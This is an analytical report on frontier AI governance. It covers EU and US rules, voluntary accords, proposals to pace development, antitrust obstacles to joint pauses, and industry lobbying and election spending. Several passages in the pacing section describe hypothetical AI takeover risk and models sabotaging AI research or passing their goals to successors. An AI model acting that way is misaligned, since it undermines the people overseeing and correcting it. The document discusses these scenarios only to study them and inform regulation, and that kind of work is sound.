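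The EU's 2026 amendment to the Act postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those duties concern uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and are separate from the duties for general-purpose models.

Article 101 of the Act allows the Commission to fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer with $20 billion in revenue could face a fine of $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation. If the company is worth $400 billion, as before, it would lose that much by waiting alone for about 39 hours. A fine that large could deter it from skipping a one-day test but not a one-month test.

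Turnover is an odd basis for comparing these companies, because some make most of their money outside AI. A conglomerate with a turnover of $400 billion, largely from advertising, could be fined $12 billion. If its AI business were worth $400 billion, the fine would slightly exceed the cost of a month's delay. The same law therefore poses a far greater threat to a diversified company than to a specialised developer with an equally dangerous model.

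Under Article 93, the Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a power that may matter more than fines. However, such an order usually comes after release and cannot stop a company from training the next model elsewhere.

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services require providers to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities if their services could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this works much like approval before public release. The assessment mostly covers content that the government considers harmful, and focuses much less on loss of control. The measures also exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public, so a Chinese developer can train as large a model as its chips allow and use it internally, much as an American one can.

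### Washington asks for volunteers

The federal government could bind all American developers at once, but since 2025 it has put more effort into stopping states from regulating AI. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in summer 2025 and dropped it. In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an order that, according to CSIS, created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and set out ways to withhold federal money from states with "onerous" ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the three state laws stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them (preemption).

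The administration became more worried about safety in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, spoke of a possible order that would let companies release such models only "after they've been proven safe". Such an order would have been close to the advance approval discussed earlier.

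The order that Trump signed in June was much weaker. Newsday (2026) reports that it lets the government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agrees. Trump had postponed an earlier signing because he feared that a similar policy would weaken America's technological lead. Earlier drafts had set the review period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

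A month of government testing would delay every developer if it were mandatory. Because it is voluntary, a company that takes part is delayed while a rival that declines is not. The leading companies agreed in August to a framework for these reviews, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the public could not see it. A month later, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still urging the president to publish the framework, without which outsiders cannot judge whether a company has kept to its terms.

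The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, signed by Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control at companies that train frontier models: monitoring of the models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The monitoring should cover cyberattacks by the models. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

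On paper, the Accord asks for more than SB 53, which leaves outside evaluation up to the company. But it has no penalties, so F is zero and no amount of auditing can satisfy the formula. Trump called the Accord morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

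Earlier promises of this kind have a poor record. Twenty AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. CSIS cites a tracker that later gave one of them, Anthropic, a B− for keeping its commitments and the other leading developers a C or worse. The Accord might do better, since it has few signatories and the president has staked some of his reputation on it. It also expressly allows its measures to be made law later.

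Washington has the power to act. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export control directive that blocked people who were not American citizens from using Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models. It did not need a new statute or the company's consent. But the order applied only to Anthropic's models, so it took customers away from Anthropic without slowing its rivals.

### One national law instead of three?

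Congress could replace the state laws with a stronger rule, a weaker one or none. The White House has proposed a light national framework. It would displace state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to AGORA's summary, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

Members of Congress have offered more detailed plans. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan that would have set the state laws aside for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traces the bill to a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. The bill would require risk-management frameworks, independent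 audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

This resembles Illinois's law on a national scale. It would set another minimum safety standard but leave companies free to train models as fast as they liked. Its main attraction for them is a single set of rules. Replacing the state laws would not make the companies much less safe if the national duties were at least as strict and a regulator had the staff to enforce them. If Congress instead left enforcement to an agency without money or expertise, few companies would have reason to fear the national standard.

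None of this is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to start again in a Congress under new control. That Congress might want stricter duties for companies or care less about overriding the states.

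The state laws already allow for a federal one. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. California and New York can each let a developer follow an equally strict federal rule on incident reports instead of their own, and Illinois has a similar arrangement that also requires equivalent audits. A company therefore doesn't need preemption to avoid filing the same incident report under several sets of rules, as long as Congress sets a standard at least as strict.

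### A lawsuit that asks for a halt

No legislature has ordered AI companies to stop developing their most advanced models, but a group of nonprofits has asked a court to do so. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Public Citizen and others sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November. The nonprofits base their case on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

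Unlike a fine, an order to stop would not let a company pay and carry on. It would also bind five leading rivals at once, but not developers outside the case.

The suit is only a few weeks old, and the plaintiffs face the difficulty of persuading a judge that developing frontier models is an unfair business practice in a state whose legislature chose to regulate it through disclosure. SB 53 partly helps them because it states that its duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing remedies. A judge might still be reluctant to halt an industry under a general consumer statute, and any order to do so would face appeals.

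### The case for starting with disclosure

Current law barely changes the incentive to hurry. A large developer in California would gain far more from a week's lead than it could be fined for the shortcut that produced it. Europe's fines could exceed the gain from a small shortcut, and a recall could hurt more, but neither limits how fast a company trains its next model. On these figures, developers who were in a prisoner's dilemma before California's SB 53 took effect are still in one.

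Disclosure can do more in an assurance game. In the example at the beginning, a company held back if it thought its rival was more than 50% likely to do the same. If reading a rival's framework, and knowing that the state can punish lies about it, raises that estimate from 40% to 60%, holding back becomes the company's best choice, even without a large fine. The laws help by requiring all the large developers to publish on the same subjects. But developers learn least about the rival work they have most reason to fear, because redactions hide trade secrets and the reports on internal models go only to officials.

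A company's report may also make competitors hurry if it reveals a startling new capability, although a report that describes careful testing may reassure them. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take greater risks when they can see that a rival is close behind.

The better argument for disclosure is that later rules will depend on it. Officials can learn from frameworks, incident reports and audits how to tell careful developers from careless ones before a legislature lets them impose larger penalties or stop a training run. CSIS quotes a 2025 index in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale dangers such as bioterrorism. A legislature that wanted to require such tests would first have to know which companies were already running them and how.

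Under SB 53, from January 2027, California must publish yearly summaries of the incidents and whistleblower reports it has reviewed, and its Department of Technology must advise each year on whether the law still covers the right developers. From 2028, New York's office must recommend changes to the state's law. These requirements are a sensible way to build up a regulator over five or ten years, but they are much less adequate if the developers are right that they may be close to automating their own research.

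## What would a national limit on pace require?

No law now in force limits how fast a company may develop AI. *How to pace the US frontier* is one of the few detailed plans for such a law. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in August 2026, a week after the employees' open letter. The group spent only about a week on its ideas and calls them tentative. The plan suggests four rules that the federal government could adopt roughly in order of difficulty, with the second and third as alternatives.

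| | What a company must do | Who checks | What the government sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | Stop improving its most capable models | Auditors | When the pause ends |
| **Compute shares** | Spend at least 70% of its compute on customers and 25% on published safety research | Auditors with the access of employees | The shares, which it adjusts as it measures capability |
| **Older models only** | Use only models at least nine months old for AI research | Auditors who can see what the models are doing | The minimum age |
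| **Risk limit** | Keep its estimated risk of an AI takeover below a ceiling | Several outside risk assessors | The ceiling, for example 1% a month |

### How each rule would work

The pause also covers models that a company uses only internally. In the simplest version, a company must either use its compute to serve customers with existing models or leave it idle. Any training breaks this rule, so auditors don't have to judge its purpose. Companies could still stockpile data and find cheaper ways to run models, so the Project treats the pause as a stopgap.

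Compute shares would let companies resume some training, with 5% of their compute left for making models more capable. Officials would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, because most projects mix the two and companies know far more about them than officials do. The Project would require companies to publish the results and most of the code from their safety share. A company that used this share to improve its models would then pay the full cost of work that also benefited its rivals.

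A company may keep its best models out of safety experiments if the published code would reveal how they work. The Project would start with a safety share of about 5%, let researchers ask the auditors for permission to withhold details, and raise the share once the arrangement was producing useful work.

Customers are another possible loophole. A developer could have a friendly firm generate training data with its model and then buy the data back, so a limit would have to bar developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' data. Customers could still use the model for their own AI research, and a rule that reserves 70% of compute for customers would leave them plenty of compute for that research.

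The Project assumes that discoveries from the safety share would speed up capabilities about as much as another 5% of compute, so the effective research share is 10%. In Gan's model, holding all three companies to 10% lowered the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 52%, not counting any benefit from the extra safety research.

The age limit works differently, because its effect grows with the speed of progress. The length of software tasks that AI can complete alone doubles about every four months, according to figures from the evaluation group METR that Felstead (2026) cites in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* At that rate, a nine-month-old model can handle tasks about a fifth as long as the newest model can. If the length doubled every month, the newest model could handle tasks about 500 times as long as the older one could. Someone who doubts that AI will rapidly improve itself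 gives up little by accepting the rule, since on that view it will hardly slow anyone down. The rule also postpones the day when a model is good enough to sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its goals.

The Project prefers the risk limit in theory. Outside assessors would each estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to an irreversible AI takeover, and the company's score would be a weighted average of their estimates. Gan took the 18-month race and its 75% risk from the Project's example, in which regulation could cut that risk to about 40% without letting China overtake. Spread over three companies and 18 months, 40% is just under 1% per company per month. If the slowdown stretched the period to 30 months, the same total would allow each company about 0.6% a month.

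A limit of 1% a month is very high. American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight-hours, and 1% a month is about 14,000 times that hourly rate. The Project itself makes the comparison with aviation, and adds that companies may find even 1% hard to achieve while AI is changing so quickly.

### Which rule is best?

A fixed compute share provides most of its extra time early, when models are still fairly weak. The Project would prefer that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can help more with safety research. The age limit does better here, and the risk limit can do better still because it also rewards precautions other than delay. For example, if a company caught a model trying to pass its goals on to its successor, the company could lower its risk score by withdrawing that model, whereas a compute share would let the company carry on.

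But nobody knows how to measure the risk of an AI takeover to within a percentage point. The assessors would face heavy pressure from companies whose next model depended on the estimate, and an assessor who gave way could always claim that the estimate was an honest judgement. The compute share is crude, but an auditor can check it by counting chips. A government that had to act next month should probably choose the pause or the compute share, and work towards the risk limit.

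The Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by the time of the "Automated Coder", when a company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for this milestone range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start aggressive pacing now, but all want a moderate trial. Waiting is risky because companies may have gone well beyond the milestone by the time everyone agrees it has passed.

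### What the government already has

According to the AI Futures Project, the American government could already require companies to pace development, with "essentially no further preparation". It argues that a pause is simple to describe, that the companies are few, and that harsh penalties, interviews and whistleblower protections together might be enough to expose cheating. It does not identify a statute that authorises such an order, and it accepts that some of its proposals may need congressional approval, as may an agency with the power to compel audits.

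A pace rule must define what it covers. State laws already use a threshold of 10^26 training operations, but such a threshold quickly becomes outdated. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. After two years, a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations today might need about 10^25 on the slow estimate, or less than 3 × 10^22 on the fast one. Rules on compute shares can avoid part of this problem by covering every company that controls more than a set number of chips, regardless of how much compute it uses to train any one model.

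The government also has to see how companies use their compute and their internal models. Under the state laws, officials get only periodic summaries about internal models. Private evaluators have seen more. METR has had access to Anthropic's systems similar to an employee's, and many companies have begun to give it information for a report on frontier risks. But the evaluators depend on the companies' consent, which a company could withdraw just when they find something that would be expensive for it.

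There are some expert assessors, but not many. The Commerce Department has a Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let it test their models before release. METR's risk report contains no numerical estimates of risk, so even the most experienced assessors have yet to show that they can produce the estimates the risk limit requires.

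The power to order a halt is the weakest of the four capacities. Cravath (2026) recounts that the June directive cutting off foreign users from two of Anthropic's models came only days after the broad release of one of them. The federal government can evidently act fast to restrict who uses a model, but the directive is little evidence of whether it has the authority to stop a company from training the next one. None of the state laws described in the previous section gives an official that power.

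Amodei asked for part of it that same month. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory testing and a legal power to block or deter dangerous deployments, and that his ideas went far beyond anything being seriously considered in Washington. Even his proposal concerned deployment, whereas a pace rule has to cover work inside the company. The Project's claim is therefore technically plausible but legally doubtful, and a company ordered to pause tomorrow would have good reason to challenge the order in court.

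### How a government could lose the option

A government that does nothing now may find it harder to limit the pace of AI development later. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined what could go wrong with a strict regime. It would ban training above a compute threshold, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that would make the threshold useless. He sorted the possible failures by how easily a government could reverse them.

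Better algorithms are among the worst threats to a national limit on pace, because nobody can make researchers forget a discovery. If better algorithms eventually let someone train a dangerous model on a single consumer chip, limits on compute would stop working. The spread of chips is difficult to reverse, though perhaps not impossible. Most computing power for AI is still in fairly few large data centres, but smuggling and ordinary sales are putting more chips in places that no government tracks. By contrast, a government could recover from losing to company lobbyists, or from finding out that its chip monitors were easy to fool.

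Training a dangerous model would also be almost impossible to undo. A company may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it. A trained model is made up of numbers called weights. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on one ordinary disk, and normal training leaves many copies on different machines. Even a company that deleted its model could not prove it had done so. Barnett includes models that can automate AI research among the dangerous ones, because they could find better algorithms without a large training run.

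The simplest form of the pause has a problem if a company already has a model that can do AI research. A rule that sends all the company's compute to customers stops training but leaves the model running. Barnett would therefore want to stop development before such a model exists, or else monitor what people use it for.

Some of Barnett's worries matter less for a national rule, because he is thinking mainly of agreements between states that distrust each other. He says his measures are less useful to a government that will accept lower assurance. The American developers are a handful of large companies with thousands of employees, known data centres and enormous electricity bills, so any of them would find it hard to hide a training run from auditors. The greater threat to a national rule is that training becomes cheap enough for other companies to reach the same capabilities.

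Barnett's recommendations are less demanding than a halt. Governments would track AI chips, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying it. They would also make developers report their capabilities and might station inspectors permanently at those companies, as American regulators do at nuclear plants. Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so he cannot say how long governments have.

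### Why companies cannot simply agree on a pace

Companies have most of the knowledge and control that the government lacks. They know what their models can do, control the chips, and can order their staff to stop work. But an agreement among them to slow down might be illegal.

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal per se, meaning courts condemn them without considering justifications. Agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se, and Felstead points out that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement by rivals to stop developing and releasing products.

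The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. If each decides alone to pause after a worrying test, there is no agreement and little risk. If each instead signs a contract with the same auditor, who tells them when to stop, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal pact, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. A formal pact among the companies carries the most risk. The promises, inspections and penalties that would make it work are also the evidence a prosecutor would need.

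Safety may not be an adequate defence even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers once argued before the Supreme Court that its members should be allowed to refuse competitive bidding because it would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with frontier AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside the market. A company's lawyers would still have to warn of years in court and damages of three times the actual loss.

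*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes a case that customers of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed in California on 18 September, six days after Amodei called for a slower pace and the heads of the other three developers publicly agreed. The plaintiffs say that slower progress would give them less for their money, and they cite the employees' letter from July as an early sign of coordination. They accept that a company may slow down alone, and that all of them may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. Several executives praising the same essay is weak evidence of a binding deal, but the suit shows that companies considering one risk being sued.

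In Europe, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union similarly prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition, and specifically mentions those that limit production or technical development. Such an agreement can still be lawful if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. Developers would have to argue that a safer model counts as progress even if it arrives a year late. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler not to compete on making diesel exhaust cleaner than the law required. Unlike that deal, which made cars dirtier, a pause is meant to make AI safer, but the Commission evidently regards an agreement to hold back technology as a cartel.

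### A licence to slow down

The state can remove the antitrust obstacle by ordering the companies to slow down or by letting them make their own agreement. Felstead notes that the problem would largely disappear under an order, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

The most developed proposal for a private agreement is the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, drafted in July. It would let companies agree to delay or limit the training, testing, use or release of AI to reduce certain dangers, including help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, and AI self-improvement that could lead to either. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department's antitrust chief in writing before starting, but would not need approval.

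A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove in court that it had acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of the agreement served any other purpose. This would be hard to prove, because training less would also save the companies billions. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the danger overall, for example by holding back careful companies while leaving a reckless one free. The notices would stay secret, so the public might never learn what pace the companies had chosen.

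The bill has no penalty for a company that breaks the agreement, so it might be enough in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. But Huamani reports that Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would agree to one, and that President Trump also rejected the calls for regulation. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that they wanted to keep newcomers out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

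Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the companies' sincerity because they wanted both safety regulation and an antitrust exemption. The two requests are compatible, since a company that wants a common limit might accept one set by regulators or one agreed among the companies. But a legislature has good reason to be more suspicious of an exemption, because it lets the companies choose the limit.

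Some people think no antitrust exemption is needed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presented its contributors with the view that existing law can already distinguish genuine, narrow safety cooperation from collusion. Altman has said that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption to begin work, while Amodei asked only for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Discussing test methods carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing on a date to stop training, and most of the disagreement is about the latter.

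Clearer official guidance would help a little. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked for ideas about new ones in February 2026, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) replied that some technology companies want guidance on collaborations involving AI. The International Center for Law & Economics proposed a safe harbour for research collaborations with a combined market share of up to 25%, which would not cover a pact among all the leading developers. Companies can ask the agencies about a particular plan, but Just Security notes that an answer often takes months. Even if the agencies did not object, customers and state attorneys general could still sue.

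### Build first and restrict later?

In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock argue that governments should prepare to regulate AI without yet restricting anyone. They reason that AI may transform society within ten years, that nobody can predict which dangers it will bring, and that competent institutions take years to build. They therefore want governments to hire experts, gather information and create flexible legal powers now. They consider the stakes so high that they would spend almost any amount of public money on these preparations, even on a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing.

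They oppose strict rules now because governments have been bad at predicting technology. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. They think excessive regulation of nuclear power kept dirtier fuels in use and probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution. Rules are also hard to repeal once companies and officials have organised themselves around them.

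In the short term, this programme overlaps a good deal with Barnett's and with the trials that the AI Futures Project wants. The disagreement is about whether the government will still be able to impose restrictions by the time it has prepared. Suppose a capable regulator takes four years to build. Starting now is about right if Automated Coder arrives in 2030, but if it arrives in 2027, the regulator will open three years late, and by then the companies may have trained models that nobody can reliably delete. Winter and Bullock accept that strong rules could become necessary if serious dangers appear, but somebody would have to notice those dangers early enough for the rules to help.

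### What delay costs

Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A pace rule that works would postpone some of those cures. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, which is a very optimistic assumption, a one-year delay would mean 30 million more deaths. The delay would still save more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowered the chance of a disaster that kills all eight billion people by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

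Gan's model gives much higher estimates, but it assumes that people use the extra time to make AI safer. If they learn nothing, the delay causes deaths without preventing any. Winter and Bullock add that AI might prevent other catastrophes, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, so slower progress could raise the total risk. Compute shares would, however, leave existing models on sale, and doctors and biologists could keep using them. The rule would delay only the added benefits of later models, though these may be large.

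### Power over a handful of companies

A government that can stop any training run can also favour a friendly company or punish a critic. The AI Futures Project thinks the risk limit is the easiest of its rules to abuse. An official who wanted to harm one developer could pressure the assessors to raise their risk estimate, and nobody could prove that the higher estimate was dishonest. Compute shares apply to every company equally, so officials could show favouritism only by ignoring a violation, which auditors could document.

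The June directive illustrates this danger because it restricted only Anthropic's models. Foreign customers noticed too. Cravath reports that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, suggested Europeans would not buy American AI if they feared Washington might cut them off. A legislature could reduce the danger by writing the same numerical limit for every developer into the law and letting a court review each order to halt. The rule would then adapt more slowly, and a risk limit would lose much of the flexibility that makes it attractive.

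## What if the companies shape the regulator?

Every AI company has a reason to influence a government that can reward or ruin it. Regulatory capture means steering regulation towards the regulated industry's interests and away from the public's. If the frontier developers captured their regulator, the government would still have the power to stop the race but would not use it.

### Why a small group can beat the public

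In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually secures the regulation that governs it, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. One of his examples was the American quota on oil imports. It cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, or $25 for each of some 200 million Americans, although the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. Hardly anyone would study oil policy to save $25, but a refiner with millions at stake would hire lobbyists. A politician who opposed the quota would win few votes and face an industry ready to fund his opponent's campaign.

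The refiners preferred a quota to cash because cash would have attracted new refiners to share it. Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since Congress created the board in 1938.

Small groups also organise more easily, a point Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021). The frontier developers are a very small group with a great deal at stake. The $400 billion developer in the earlier examples would lose $11 billion by waiting alone for a month. A member of the public may have much more than $25 at stake, including her life, but she can't easily find out how large the danger is, and her one vote will hardly change the policy.

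Stigler's own evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railways. He found that the limits were tighter where the average rail haul was short, as you would expect if the railways had influenced them. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. But states with better roads also allowed heavier trucks, as a legislature would if it only wanted to protect its roads. In his study of licensed occupations, such as barbers and vets, more than half of the effects he estimated were not statistically significant.

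He also thought politicians follow a majority that feels strongly. An industry gets its way most easily when other people barely care, so the developers' influence should depend partly on how much voters come to care about AI.

### Money, staff, information and outlook

Companies can influence officials by donating to campaigns or threatening to fund an opponent. They can also hire officials when they leave office. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, joined the French developer Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted the company. An official who hopes for such a job may go easy on a future employer even if neither has promised the other anything.

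AI companies probably influence regulators most through information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that lawmakers who know they lack expertise ask the people who have it, and in AI those people mostly work for large companies with an interest in the answer. A developer can withhold a bad test result, publicise a good one, or send an agency more pages than its staff can read. Even if nobody is corrupt, an agency that has to rely on a developer's own account will seldom catch that developer cutting safety work.

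A shared outlook is the hardest influence to detect, because an official who admires the founders of AI companies, or assumes that only engineers understand the risks, will sincerely agree with the companies.

None of this is capture by itself, because regulators need to hear from the industry. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts industry influence as capture only when it leads to a policy outcome that goes against the public interest. By that definition, it is not capture when a lobbyist persuades a legislator to drop a useless rule.

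A reasonable way to tell persuasion from capture is to ask whether the official would have made the same decision after hearing the same facts from somebody with nothing to gain. An outsider would need to see the draft, the final text, the requests companies made in between and an independent opinion of the companies' reasons. Persuasion is more likely if independent experts had recommended the same change. A change that helps one company and that nobody will defend in public looks much more like capture.

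### What the studies of AI policy found

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts on AI policy in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The experts were mostly American and came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. None was working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of ways to influence policy and asked which ones the industry was using.

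Experts mentioned agenda-setting in 15 interviews, meaning that companies influence which problems and solutions officials discuss. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10 and the selective release of information in nine. Only four experts considered donations and gifts important. One former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight over technical details, where officials are bound to feel they are losing. Another expert pointed out that companies pay for some technical posts in government that would otherwise be unfunded.

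Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, but most did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy. These are informed impressions, and the number of experts who mention a channel of influence doesn't measure its effect. The interviews took place before any American state had passed a law on frontier models and before AI companies had spent much on elections.

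A larger study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. These counts are less informative than they seem. The list includes breaking copyright law and hyping a product, which a company can do without influencing any regulator. Two people read each article separately, and in 35 articles they initially did not agree on a single mechanism. They settled their differences by discussion. The study shows that journalists often report such conduct, but Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

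### What $79 million bought

The industry's political spending could be seen more directly in the 2026 elections to Congress. Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on an election if they do not coordinate with a candidate. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reports from official filings that the network had raised $50.8 million by the end of 2025. Its main donors are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who eventually gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife.

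A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to a nonprofit tied to the network. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic stipulated that its donations not fund election campaigns, but Amodei personally gave the network $1 million.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Although that is a lot of money for a campaign, it is very little for the industry. The $400 billion developer would lose as much by waiting alone for about five hours.

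The networks spent $50.7 million of it in the primaries, where the parties choose their candidates. More than $20 million of that went into the race for the Democratic nomination in a Manhattan district, where Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, was running. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Other legislators may have learned that writing an AI law can bring $8 million of hostile advertising. But the result is weak evidence that either network's spending works, because Public First spent more and its candidate lost, and the district still chose someone who wants safer AI.

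The industry was more cautious in the general election. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

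Leading the Future had a much better record in the primaries, where CNBC reported at one stage that 25 of its 28 candidates had won and only one had lost. But a committee can raise its win rate by backing candidates who would win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PACs were the model for the AI ones, spreads small sums over safe seats to raise its win rate and reward loyalty.

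Some of the advertisements were not about AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online campaigns. One praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting Trump's movement, and another recommended a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Voters who respond to such messages have not endorsed anyone's AI policy, but the winner may still feel grateful to the donor.

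These losses show that the industry could not buy close elections. Its spending may still have bought influence, because gratitude for its support and fear of its opposition affect future votes in Congress. Leading the Future also has more than $20 million left. The new Congress's decision on whether to override the state laws will be a better test of the industry's influence.

The industry's bigger problem may be that people have begun to care. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Stigler thought politicians would obey a majority that felt strongly, and this looks like one. But someone who objects to a data centre near her home may have no opinion on how companies should test a model.

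### What happened to SB 1047

California's SB 1047 is a useful case because its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, openly said that he had accepted several of Anthropic's proposals, though not all. His February 2024 bill would have created a state agency for frontier models and let the attorney general seek penalties from a developer that neglected its safety duties, even if nobody had been hurt. Anthropic asked him to remove both provisions. In August, he dropped the agency and limited most penalties to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

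The second change was central to the bill because it shifted the penalty from cutting corners on safety towards causing a disaster, when a company may be unable to pay. But there was a reasonable argument for it, since officials who could not yet tell careful developers from careless ones would have punished some of the wrong companies. An independent expert might have given Wiener the same advice, so although Anthropic clearly influenced the text, it is much less clear that it captured anyone.

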